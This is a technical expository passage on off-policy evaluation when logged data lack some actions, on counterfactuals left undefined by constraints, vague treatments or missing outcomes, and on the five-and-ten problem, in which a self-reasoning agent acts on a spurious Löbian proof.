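Because a₁ is always 0 in the log, player 1 earns 0.4 on average in both games. The noise and the other players' payoffs are also the same. If player 1 switched to a₁ = 1, its average payoff would be 0.50 in game 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.55 in game 2.

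The logs have the same distribution in both games, so any procedure that guesses the game from the log will guess game 2 with the same probability q in each. The guess is wrong with probability q in game 1 and 1 − q in game 2, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more. A coin toss is wrong with probability 1/2 in both games, so no procedure has a lower worst-case error probability than a coin toss, whatever the sample size.

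The payoff from the switch is therefore well defined but unidentified. Wang and colleagues designed a method that chooses among payoff models but abstains when it would have to evaluate them on actions that the log cannot contain.

### Keeping the original question

A researcher who still wants to estimate V(π) has to add information about the unlogged actions. One way is to extrapolate: fit a model of rewards to the logged actions and use its predictions for the others. If the model predicts that 40 percent of evening users would play the podcast, the estimated value is 0.5. This answers the original question, but only if the model is right in a context where nobody has checked it.

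The doubly robust estimator, a popular combination of a reward model and inverse-propensity weights, is also subject to this condition. It starts with the model's predictions and uses logged rewards to correct them. Sachdeva and colleagues show that it cannot correct predictions for unlogged actions, so any errors in those predictions remain. In their experiments, which used datasets with known answers, the methods that relied on a reward model did well when the model was good and became much worse as the researchers removed input features from it.

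Extrapolation is even harder when an action is new, because there are no similar contexts in which it was logged. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) uses the features that new actions share with old ones, and *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses data from other domains. Both approaches need some assumption about what carries over from the old actions or the other domains.

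Tamano's method uses earlier contexts, which many systems already store. People who were once in the same context may now be in different ones, and the logging policy may have taken the action in some of those. The method assumes that, given the earlier context and the action, the reward model's error does not depend on the current context. This is weaker than assuming that the reward model is correct.

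Suppose all the podcast users had the same earlier context, and the model predicts a play rate of 0.5 in the morning and 0.4 in the evening. In the log, the morning rate is 0.6, so the model is too low by 0.1. If it is also too low by 0.1 in the evening, then t is 0.5 and the target policy's value is 0.55. The model can be wrong in both contexts, as long as the two errors are equal. The evening error cannot be checked, because the log has no evening plays to compare with the prediction.

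Researchers who do not trust any single prediction can report a range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value into a part that the log identifies and a part that it does not. In the podcast example, these parts are 0.3 and 0.5t. They then assume that an action's expected reward changes gradually between contexts, by at most L times the distance between them. The researcher chooses L and the measure of distance.

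If the morning and evening contexts are 0.2 apart, the bounds are as follows.

| Limit on how fast rewards change | Evening play rate, t | Value of the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| L = 2 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| L = 3 or more | 0 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

The last row is the worst-case range, which does not assume smoothness. Under the smoothness assumption, each logged context limits the reward in an unlogged context, and the tightest limits give the bounds. Khan and colleagues prove that no narrower bounds are valid under this assumption alone, even with unlimited data.

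L, the limit on how fast rewards can change, is difficult to choose. The method was tested on samples drawn from a biological dataset of 1,299 labelled observations, after removing every action that the logging policy would have chosen with a probability below 5 percent. With L = 1 and samples of 5,000, the rewards fitted to the logged region always changed faster than the limit allowed, so the method gave no valid bounds. With L = 3 and samples of 10,000, the bounds contained the true value, to within 0.01, about 97 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for worst-case bounds. Logged data can therefore show that a limit is too strict where actions were logged, but not that a limit which holds there also holds where nothing was logged.

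### Changing the question

Other methods avoid the unlogged actions by evaluating something else. The most direct method forbids those actions by setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the target policy's remaining probabilities until they sum to one. This gives the value of a new policy, but that policy is undefined wherever the target policy takes only unlogged actions. On evening visits, the target policy always recommends the podcast, so removing it leaves nothing to scale up, and someone would have to decide what the service should recommend instead. Sachdeva and colleagues found that policies learned under this restriction performed poorly, and they suspect that it often removes the best actions.

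They prefer to restrict the set of policies. A service searching for a good policy might consider only those that take unlogged actions at most 5 percent of the time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the inverse-propensity estimator then understates each policy's value by at most 0.05. This worked well in their experiments and needs no reward model, so it seems a sensible way to choose a policy. But it only helps to choose among policies in the restricted set, which would exclude the podcast policy because it takes an unlogged action half the time.

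Causal inference has similar methods, which replace the target policy with one that the data support and so change the question. For the clinic that treats all its severe patients and half of its mild ones, the original question was how many patients would recover if it treated nobody.

*Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) studies interventions that shift each person's existing chance of treatment. If the clinic halved every patient's odds of treatment, it would treat a third of its mild patients instead of half. It would still treat all the severe patients, because this kind of shift leaves a probability of 0 or 1 unchanged. The records identify the resulting recovery rate, 64 percent, without information about untreated severe patients.

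*Flip interventions* stay closer to the original plan because they depart from the target treatment only where positivity fails (*Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions*, 2025). In the clinic, the plan would become "treat nobody except the severe patients", with a recovery rate of 62 percent. Both numbers may be useful to a clinic that would never leave a severe patient untreated anyway, but they don't measure what would happen to those patients without treatment.

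With doses and other continuous treatments, the problem often arises at the edge of the observed range. Suppose a policy adds 10 units to everyone's dose and nobody in the data has a dose above 100. Anyone above 90 would leave the observed range. *Proximal Causal Inference for Modified Treatment Policies* (2025) describes two fixes. Researchers can average only over people who have room for the full increase, which changes the population, or they can taper the increase near the limit, which changes the policy. One such taper would move a person at 70 to 80 and a person at 90 to 95, and leave a person at 100 unchanged.

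A modified policy can still require actions that are missing from the data. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) includes policies that change one treatment in a mixture and hold the others fixed, which could produce combinations that nobody has received. It bounds the effect of the modified policy, so a researcher who switches to such a policy may still get a range rather than a single number.

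### When the logging policy never varies

Some services always show the same list of items to users in the same context. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three items, which can appear in six orders. The logging policy always uses one order, and the new policy uses that order only 10 percent of the time. The other five orders have undefined weights, so the usual estimator leaves out all the reward the new policy would get in the remaining 90 percent of cases.

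Their alternative relies on the randomness in users' clicks. A reward such as a purchase occurs only after a click, and users may click on any item in the list, even if the list never changes. The new estimator therefore multiplies each item's rewards by its click probability under the new policy, divided by its click probability under the logging policy. In the example, the third item has a 20 percent chance of a click under the logging policy and a 48 percent chance under the new one, so its rewards get a weight of 2.4.

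Tanaka and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased for the original value under two conditions. First, any item that users might click under the new policy must have had some chance of a click under the logging policy. Second, once a user clicks on an item, the expected reward must not depend on the rest of the list. The second condition is plausible for some purchases, but a shopper who has just seen a cheaper alternative might behave differently.

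The proof also assumes that the click probabilities are known. In practice the service has to estimate them, including for orders it has never shown. If users of some kind have only ever seen an item in third place, the service can't tell from their records how often they would click on it in first place. So the method still has to extrapolate, but about clicks instead of whole lists. That may be much easier, since click behavior is probably more similar across users and items. The method does not help with an item that the service never displayed.

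### Differences that are identified when the values are not

A service choosing between two policies may need only the difference between their values, and the unknown parts can cancel. Suppose a second policy also recommends the podcast in the evening, but in the morning recommends an album that 50 percent of users play. Its value is 0.25 + 0.5t. The log identifies neither policy's value, but the first is better by 0.05 whatever t is.

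*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) gives the general condition. If the logging policy chose at random with known probabilities and nothing is known about unlogged rewards except their limits, the difference is identified exactly when both policies give each unlogged action the same probability in every context. Otherwise the difference has a range of possible values, whose width is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards multiplied by the average amount by which the policies' probabilities for unlogged actions differ. If the second policy recommended a logged album in the evening instead of the podcast, the range would be 0.5 wide.

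Li applied this to programs that choose which software tool to use for a request, in five test runs where some tools had no chance of appearing in the log. The baseline policy matched words in the request to tool descriptions, and the new policy used a learned model. At first the log identified neither policy's value nor the difference between them, and the range of possible differences was 0.13 wide on average. Li then made the new policy keep the baseline's choice whenever the two disagreed and at least one of their choices was unlogged. With this change, the log identified the difference in all five runs, but the difference was between the baseline and the altered policy rather than the original new policy.

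Making the new policy abstain instead of using unlogged tools widened the average range to 0.21, presumably because the two policies now differed in cases where both had chosen the same unlogged tool. Even with the difference identified, sampling error was too large for Li to certify an improvement over the baseline in any run.

### Identified values that are exponentially hard to estimate

The reverse problem occurs when the logging policy takes every action but rarely in the right sequence. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) gives an example in which every action has probability at least 1/6 at every step.

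An agent travels along one of two lanes that look identical. At each step it can continue or pass through one of two gates, which move it to lane 0 or lane 1. Two possible worlds differ only in whether continuing at the first step leads to lane 0 or lane 1. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1. The target policy always continues, so its value is 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other.

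Passing through a gate erases the effect of the first step, so a logged journey can help to distinguish the worlds only if the agent never used a gate. The probability of this for a journey of H steps is (1/3)(2/3)ᴴ⁻², which is about 15 percent for 4 steps and about 1 in 22,000 for 24 steps.

| Steps | Logged journeys needed to find the right value 90 percent of the time |
|---|---|
| 4 | 43 |
| 12 | 1,110 |
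| 24 | 143,982 |

These figures are for the best possible estimator, which is given a full description of both worlds and has to determine only which one is real. The value is identified at every length, because the two worlds always imply different distributions of data, and some finite number of journeys is always enough to tell them apart. But that number grows in proportion to (3/2)ᴴ, so it soon exceeds what anyone could collect. Jajoo verified the main proofs in the proof checker Lean.

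When the relevant records are rare, a modest log can look as if an action is missing. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, warn against confusing the two. Capping very large weights can stabilize an estimate when the relevant records are rare, but it cannot identify a value when they are impossible. Treating rare records as impossible also leads researchers to report wider bounds than they need. In Jajoo's example, a researcher who could run the target policy would need only seven journeys, however long they were.

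## When does an untaken treatment have no defined effect?

An untaken treatment has no defined effect if its description rules out every result or fits several different ones. The effects are defined for the clinic that always treats its severe patients and for the podcast that the streaming service never recommends in the evening, because someone could withhold the treatment or recommend the podcast, and something definite would happen. But other values in causal inference are ill-defined, including some that concern treatments people receive every day. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) therefore covers positivity and the definition of the counterfactual outcome in separate sections.

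### Variables linked by definition

Suppose two researchers study heatstroke, and one records temperature in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, combine their work into a single model. TC and TF are the two temperatures, HS is 1 if the patient has heatstroke, and U stands for background conditions:

TC := U  
HS := 1 if TC ≥ 40, otherwise 0  
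Constraint: TF = 1.8 × TC + 32

The constraint is not a causal equation. It holds by definition, so no intervention can break it.

If U is 35, the temperature is 35°C (TC), or 95°F (TF), and the patient is safe. Setting TC to 40 makes TF 104 and causes heatstroke. If we set TF to 104 instead, the first equation still sets TC to 35. These two values violate the constraint, so the model has no solution. In this formalism, a claim about an intervention is true if it holds in every solution. Since there are no solutions, "the patient would have heatstroke" and "the patient would not have heatstroke" are both vacuously true.

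Beckers and colleagues fix the question by disconnecting TC, which means deleting its equation and letting the constraint determine its value. Setting TF to 104 then makes TC 40, and the patient has heatstroke. The original question lacked an instruction to let the Celsius temperature change too, and no amount of data on heatstroke could have supplied it.

In a dataset, this problem would look exactly like a positivity violation. No patient has ever been at 35°C and 104°F at once, just as no severe patient in the clinic has gone untreated. But severe patients would have some recovery rate if they went untreated, whereas there is no rate of heatstroke at 35°C and 104°F, because 35°C is 95°F.

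A standard causal model can hide this difference. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2011) describes a model with one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says "hello" loudly. Setting the first to "no" and the second to "yes" is meaningless, because nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying it. Yet if another variable's equation took both as inputs, it would return a number for this combination. So a number from a model shows that a value is well defined only if the model describes a possible situation. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore advise against using variables whose values are logically related. They and Beckers later introduced constraints that allow such variables but exclude the impossible combinations.

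Constraints can also leave a question with too many answers. Total cholesterol is the sum of HDL, which helps clear the arteries; LDL, which clogs them; and VLDL, which raises harmful fats called triglycerides. Suppose a patient has 50 units of HDL, 120 of LDL and 30 of VLDL, for a total of 200. If the total were 220 instead, the effect on the plaque in the patient's arteries would depend on how much of each kind made up that total.

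| Equations disconnected | Cholesterol levels | Plaque |
|---|---|---|
| None | No solution | Every claim is vacuously true |
| LDL | LDL rises to 140 | More |
| HDL | HDL rises to 70 | Less |
| VLDL | VLDL rises to 50 | More |
| All three | Any amounts that add up to 220 | More, less or the same |

Beckers and colleagues call the intervention in the last row ambiguous. Positivity can hold here, since a study might include thousands of people with a total cholesterol of 220. Their records would show how much plaque such people have on average, but not which kind of cholesterol the intervention is supposed to raise.

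Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, find the same ambiguity in how people spend their time. The hours in a day must add up to 24, so working an extra hour means spending an hour less on something else. The effect on health presumably depends on whether that hour comes from sleep or from watching television. The paper also points out that a variable can be ambiguous in a way that passive observation does not reveal. "Today's temperature" could mean the temperature of the air around a sensor or across a whole region. The two usually agree, but heating only the air around the sensor would have almost no effect on tomorrow's weather, while heating the region would have a large one.

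### Does obesity have an effect?

Epidemiologists have argued for years over whether a similar ambiguity affects body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman argued that observational studies of obesity and mortality leave their central question undefined because they do not specify how people would reach a given BMI. Different methods might lead to different mortality, even for the same person at the same BMI. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes their conclusion that the outcome a person would have at a BMI of 20 is "too vague a concept".

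This objection concerns the consistency assumption, which presupposes that Y(a) is a single, definite quantity. It does not concern positivity, since many people have a BMI of 20.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that this confuses a state with the means of producing it. In Pearl's view, do(obesity = x) describes a minimal hypothetical intervention that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, so the side effects of diet and exercise are not effects of obesity. Pearl also argues that Hernán and Taubman's standard would rule out too much. Doctors can change blood pressure in many ways, but it would be odd to conclude from this that blood pressure has no well-defined effect on any organ.

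An invented example helps show where each side is right. Suppose a person's ten-year risk of death falls by 0.3 percentage points for each kilogram of fat lost and rises by 0.2 points for each kilogram of muscle lost. Regular exercise lowers the risk by another percentage point, regardless of any change in weight.

| How the person loses 10 kilograms | Change in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
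| All fat, by dieting | −3 |
| All fat, by exercising | −4 |
| Half fat and half muscle, by dieting | −0.5 |

Pearl's distinction explains why dieting and exercising differ. Losing ten kilograms of fat lowers the risk by 3 points either way, and the extra point comes from exercise. But the distinction does not explain why the two diets differ. Weight is a sum, like total cholesterol, and a minimal intervention on weight does not specify whether to remove fat or muscle. Pearl accepts that BMI is only a coarse proxy and that a description of obesity would ideally include many factors. So Hernán and Taubman seem right that the effect of BMI is ill-defined, and Pearl seems right that the effect of a fully described bodily state can be well defined even if nobody can set that state directly.

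Resolving the dispute requires a criterion for when a description is full enough. In *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al.*, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) complained that their opponents had never explained what an intervention is or what makes one well defined. VanderWeele (2018) proposed a definition in an appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*. He counts an intervention that sets X to x as well defined for an outcome if, for each person, X = x together with the state of the universe and the laws of nature entails exactly one value of the outcome, or one probability distribution for it.

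Under this test, people's ability to make a change is neither necessary nor sufficient for the change to be well defined. A change to one genetic variant can be well defined even if nobody can make it, because we can imagine the variant being different while the rest of the universe stays the same. Taking a pill is easy, but "take the pill" is ambiguous if morning and evening doses have different results. VanderWeele gives the more ambiguous example of a town's temperature being 30 degrees instead of 40, which might also require the wind, the air pressure and the weather in neighboring towns to differ.

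Pearl would hold these other factors fixed and change only the temperature, but that may not always be possible. Tire pressure, an example Pearl uses, obeys the ideal gas law, so it can't change unless the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas does. Changing the pressure while holding all three fixed would leave no solution, as with the two temperature scales. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) proposes a new type of model partly because ordinary structural causal models do not represent such laws correctly.

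Tire pressure probably has a well-defined effect on how bumpy a ride is. If the ride depends only on the pressure, it will be the same whether someone pumps in more air or the tire heats up. VanderWeele's test allows for this, because several states of the universe can fit the description as long as they all entail the same outcome. Whether an intervention is well defined therefore depends on the outcome. Using a coarser outcome, such as whether blood pressure is above 130 rather than its exact value, can remove some of the ambiguity.

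This also makes the obesity question partly empirical. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes an argument about trials that assign people to different ways of losing weight. If methods that work through different mechanisms improved health by similar amounts, weight loss itself would be a more plausible cause. That result would also suggest that the differences between the methods matter little for that outcome, so "losing weight" is a precise enough description.

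Donated livers differ in quality, so a patient's survival "with a transplant" may not have a single value. According to *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, survival without a transplant does not have this problem because there is only one version of not receiving a liver.

One solution is to average over the versions. VanderWeele explains that, under certain assumptions, researchers can interpret the estimated effect of a composite treatment as an average of the effects of its versions, weighted by how often similar people who were treated received each one. If a patient would live 12 years with a good liver and 7 with a poor one, and 60 percent of similar recipients got good livers, the average is 10 years. But if no similar patient has ever received a transplant, there are no weights to use. Researchers would then have to specify which liver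 they mean, and would still have no data on how such a patient fares with it.

### Outcomes that do not exist

Sometimes the treatment is clear but the outcome lacks a value. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a man named Jones who dies shortly before turning 80. Their variable for his fate has two values, one if he dies at that time and one if he goes on living. If he had never been born, neither value would apply, because both presuppose that Jones exists.

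The statistician Donald Rubin drew attention to a medical version of this problem, in which a trial measures quality of life but some patients die before the measurement. A dead patient has no quality of life to record, so the patient's potential outcome under that treatment is undefined rather than unrecorded. This can happen even when positivity holds, since a randomized trial gives every patient a chance of each treatment.

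Comparing quality of life only among survivors can make a good drug look harmful. Suppose that among every 100 patients, 60 would survive with or without the drug, with a quality of life of 70 either way. Another 20 would survive only with the drug, with a quality of life of 30, and the remaining 20 would die regardless. Average quality of life is then 60 among the 80 survivors who get the drug and 70 among the 60 survivors who don't. The drug seems to lower quality of life by 10 points, although it saves 20 people and makes nobody's life worse.

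In 2002, Rubin and Constantine Frangakis proposed limiting the comparison to patients who would survive under either treatment. Both potential outcomes exist for these patients, so the effect on them is well defined, and in the example it is zero. But researchers cannot observe which of the drug group's survivors would have lived without the drug. Even if they assume that the drug never kills anyone, they know only that 60 of the 80 survivors would have. The average quality of life of those 60 could be as high as 70 or, if they include all 20 patients who scored 30, as low as about 57. The trial therefore does not identify the effect, because its results are consistent with any value between roughly −13 and 0.

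Researchers could instead give death a score. If death counts as 0, the average score is 48 with the drug and 42 without it, and both averages are identified. But choosing the score requires a value judgment about how death compares with a poor quality of life, which the trial cannot settle.

An outcome can also fail to exist because a process never reaches equilibrium. Blom and colleagues analyze a chemical reaction in which an enzyme binds to a constantly replenished substance, the substrate, and turns it into a product. Their equations imply that if an experimenter holds the concentration of the bound form below a certain level, the substrate accumulates forever. The substrate's equilibrium concentration under that intervention is therefore undefined, although its concentration after ten minutes is still defined.

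### People who never do and people who cannot

Zivich and colleagues say a population violation involves people who "could not" have taken an action. The mathematical condition is weaker, since an action can have probability zero merely because nobody ever chooses it. Their two examples show why the difference matters.

Penicillin has a well-defined effect on hospital patients with a known allergy to it, even in a hospital that never gives it to them. If an allergic patient did receive the drug, as occasionally happens by mistake, it would have some effect, probably a bad one. Zivich and colleagues note that researchers may have no practical interest in this effect.

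The other example is the effect of pregnancy on cardiovascular health among everyone in the United States. This population includes people who have no uterus, are infertile or are past menopause. For someone without a uterus, "if this person were pregnant" could mean that the person has a transplanted uterus or has had a different body since birth, and these could affect the heart very differently. By VanderWeele's test, the counterfactual value is undefined until someone specifies which is meant. The description is less ambiguous for an infertile person who could become pregnant with medical help.

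An action that cannot be taken may still have a defined value. A hospital's rules, a lack of technology and a contradiction in terms can each make an action impossible in some sense, but only the contradiction guarantees that its value is undefined. In the other cases, whether the value is defined depends on whether the action is described precisely enough to determine an outcome.

The choice between "never does" and "cannot" affects which remedies make sense. Researchers can exclude people from the study in either case, and asking about pregnancy only among those who could become pregnant seems the natural solution here. Worst-case bounds, however, require the missing outcome to be defined. The clinic's range of 42 to 82 percent makes sense because each severe patient would either recover or not without treatment. If a person's outcome under pregnancy is undefined, filling in the best and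 worst possible values does not produce a range that contains the true answer, because there isn't one. A range can show how much the answer varies between descriptions of the action, but no amount of data will narrow it.

### Anesthesia without surgery

In some cases, researchers can define the value of a combination that never occurs by stating its parts more carefully. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* does this for pregnant women who have their appendix or gallbladder removed. An earlier study had found that their children were 31 percent more likely to be diagnosed with certain behavioral disorders, which left the question of whether the anesthesia or the surgery was responsible. No woman in the data had one without the other, so excluding the groups that violate positivity would have excluded everyone.

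The researchers replaced the single treatment "surgery with anesthesia" with two variables, n for surgery and o for anesthesia. If R(n, o) is the risk of a diagnosis by age 10, the combined effect splits into two parts:

R(1, 1) / R(0, 0) = [R(1, 1) / R(0, 1)] × [R(0, 1) / R(0, 0)]

The first ratio on the right is the effect of surgery when there is anesthesia, and the second is the effect of anesthesia alone. Both contain R(0, 1), the risk after anesthesia without surgery, which nobody has observed. The researchers consider this risk well defined because it is natural to imagine intervening on anesthesia and surgery separately. They define "anesthesia" as only the toxic effects of the drugs on the developing brain, and "surgery" as everything else, including any complications from inserting a breathing tube.

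Estimating R(0, 1) requires two strong assumptions. Surgery must affect the child's diagnosis only through certain measured events, such as infection, a long hospital stay or premature birth, and anesthesia must not affect those events. The researchers can then estimate the children's risk after surgery with anesthesia for each combination of background characteristics and measured events. They average these risks, weighting the events by how common they are among similar women who had neither surgery nor anesthesia. The resulting average includes the effect of anesthesia but not the effect of surgery.

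The study compared 31,494 exposed children with about 14.3 million unexposed ones and estimated that anesthesia alone multiplies the risk by 1.13, surgery alone by 1.02, and both together by 1.16. The result for anesthesia is sensitive to the first assumption. If surgery also raised the risk by 13 percent through something the study did not measure, such as inflammation, anesthesia might have no effect, and the large sample does not rule this out.

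The researchers do not estimate the effect of surgery without anesthesia. They regard such surgery as conceivable, but withholding anesthesia would cause harms of its own that are not of interest. Their method also cannot estimate this effect, because that would require data on women who had surgical complications without having had surgery.

The two kinds of surgery raise the problem of versions again. When they are analyzed separately, the estimated effect of anesthesia is 1.10 for appendix removal and 1.15 for gallbladder removal. The researchers suggest that if such differences matter, the overall estimate can be read as an average over the versions in their data.

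### Four combinations

Positivity can fail while an action's value is still defined, and vice versa, because positivity depends on how often people take the action, whereas whether the value is defined depends on what the action and the outcome mean.

| | Value defined | Value undefined |
|---|---|---|
| **Positivity holds** | Recovery without treatment among the clinic's mild patients, half of whom go untreated | Quality of life without the drug, for trial patients who would die without it |
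| **Positivity fails** | A child's risk of a diagnosis after anesthesia without surgery | Heatstroke at 104°F if the Celsius temperature stays at 35 |

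## How can an agent prove that taking $10 would get it nothing?

The agent can prove this because it will take $5 instead. In formal logic, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true whenever the agent does not take the $10. Strangely, the agent turns down the $10 only because it has found the proof.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible and can reason about its own program chooses between $5 and $10. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that such proofs could mislead an agent. Fallenstein describes the version with $5 and $10 in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

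### The agent and the universe

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write the problem as two programs, the agent and the universe. The agent outputs A, and the universe outputs U, the number of dollars the agent receives.

```
Universe:
  if A = 10, return 10
  if A = 5, return 5

Agent:
  for a limited time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
    "(if A = 5 then U = x) and (if A = 10 then U = y)",
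    where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
  if the search finds a proof with x > y, output 5
  otherwise, output 10
```

The agent has the text of both programs, including its own. (A program can contain a description of itself, by a standard programming trick.)

This agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. Fallenstein calls an agent a "meliorizer" if it keeps to a fallback option until it can prove that another option is better. If the search for a proof is long enough, the agent proves that the $5 is better and takes it, even though the $10 is better.

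### Löb's theorem

The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs and proofs because mathematicians can encode both as numbers.

There are two ways to say that a sentence P has a proof, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains. PA ⊢ P is a statement that we make about PA from outside. □P is a sentence of arithmetic with the same content, so it can appear inside PA's own proofs. Löb's theorem is:

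if PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

In words, if PA proves that P is true if it is provable, then PA proves P.

The theorem implies that PA can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P, so the condition is not trivial, even though we trust PA to prove only truths. Levine points out that when P is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA could prove its own consistency, it would be inconsistent.

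A standard proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P".

1. If L is provable, then PA can also prove that L is provable. Combining these two results gives a proof of P.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, then P is true.
3. The last sentence of step 2 is exactly what L means, so we have now proved L.
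4. L is therefore provable, and P follows from step 2.

PA can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it proves P.

### The spurious proof

For the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose the agent's search finds a proof of P. In this sentence x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y and the agent outputs 5.
2. The universe then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
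3. The agent does not output 10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.

So if P is provable, it is true. PA can prove this implication too, because each step of the argument depends only on the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It shows that taking the $10 has a bad result, but is valid only because the agent doesn't take the $10. The argument never uses the amount the universe pays for an output of 10, so it would work equally well if that amount were $1 million.

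The agent can check only proofs up to some length, whereas □P means that P has a proof, however long. The argument therefore needs a bounded version of Löb's theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) verifies this version in Lean for a slight extension of PA. Let P[k] be the sentence P for an agent that checks every proof of up to k symbols. Suppose the system can prove, for every large enough k, that P[k] is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then P[k] has such a proof for every k above some threshold.

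If the search is shorter than the threshold, the agent may find no proof and take the $10, so a shorter search can produce a better choice. The theorem does not give a value for the threshold. Levine lists a closely related open problem: if □P → P has a proof with k symbols, how long might the shortest proof of P be?

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post that disputes the argument, objects that even if a proof of P exists, the agent may find another relevant proof first. If it first proved that taking the $5 leads to $5 and taking the $10 leads to $10, it might stop and take the $10. The agent above can't do this, because it reacts only to proofs with x > y. The post anticipates this reply and says that an agent built to look for one particular kind of proof is not very interesting.

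This complaint is partly right. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default and the $5 the response to a proof. If the agent instead took the $5 by default and the $10 when it could prove that the $10 was better, it would quickly find the obvious proof and choose correctly. So the example shows that a reasonable-looking agent can fail in this way, but not that every agent that reasons about itself will.

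Specialists have also made mistakes about this kind of argument. In one game, two programs read each other's text, then choose whether to cooperate or defect. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. In 2022, Critch and colleagues said that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, given a long enough search, it defects against every program. If DIMCID finds a proof of the implication, it defects. The implication is then vacuously true, whatever the other program does, because DIMCID does not cooperate.

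### Why further thought does not help

The agent has not made a logical mistake that it could find by checking its work. Every sentence that it has proved is true.

The agent can even prove, from the text of the universe program, that if it outputs 10 then it gets $10. This is consistent with the spurious result that if it outputs 10 then it gets nothing, because together the two results imply only that the agent does not output 10, which is true. A longer search would not help, since the bounded theorem applies to every search limit above the threshold.

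Experience would not necessarily correct the agent either. It takes the $5 and receives $5, as it proved it would, and it never observes what would happen if it took the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant compare this with a person who knows they will take the $10. When asked what would happen if they took the $5, the person might say something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind!" This does no harm, because the $5 is the worse option anyway. The agent makes its absurd prediction about the $10, so it has no reason to reconsider taking the $5.

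### Searching short proofs first

We could remove the special treatment of 5 by having the agent search for any proof of the right form, starting with the shortest, and take whichever action the first proof favors. In the simple universe, proving that 5 leads to $5 and 10 leads to $10 takes only a few lines, so Demski and Garrabrant expect the agent to take the $10.

But this depends on the universe being easy to predict. Slepnev considers a universe that runs a long, complicated computation before it returns 10. An honest proof has to show what that computation does, so it gets much longer. A spurious proof stays about the same length because it only has to show that the agent never triggers the computation. If the universe returned 0 after the computation instead, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof.

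The objection about the order of proofs matters more for this agent. Its spurious proof has to show that the agent will find that proof before any other that would change its choice. Benson-Tilsen (2014) notes in *UDT with known search order* that an agent cannot always prove this. If it could, it could use the same argument to prove that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. Slepnev's worked example avoids the difficulty by giving the agent a proof searcher that looks only for a particular spurious sentence. A short spurious proof is therefore a danger, but being short does not guarantee that the agent will act on it.

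Benson-Tilsen works out exactly what an agent does in a model where it knows its own search order. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that provably follows from the action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

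The payoff that the agent records for an action is always either the true one or the first one on its list. If a false payoff provably follows from an action, then PA can prove that the agent does not take that action. Every payoff then provably follows from the action, so the agent records the first one on its list.

The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first payoff it checks for each action. For $5 and $10, with ties going to the $10, Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives these results:

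| First payoff checked for the $5 | First payoff checked for the $10 | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 5 | 10 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

In the third row, the agent takes the $10 only because the tie-breaking rule favors it. Benson-Tilsen proves that checking the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only kind of order that guarantees the best choice, whatever the true payoffs are.

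### Choosing the provably best outcome

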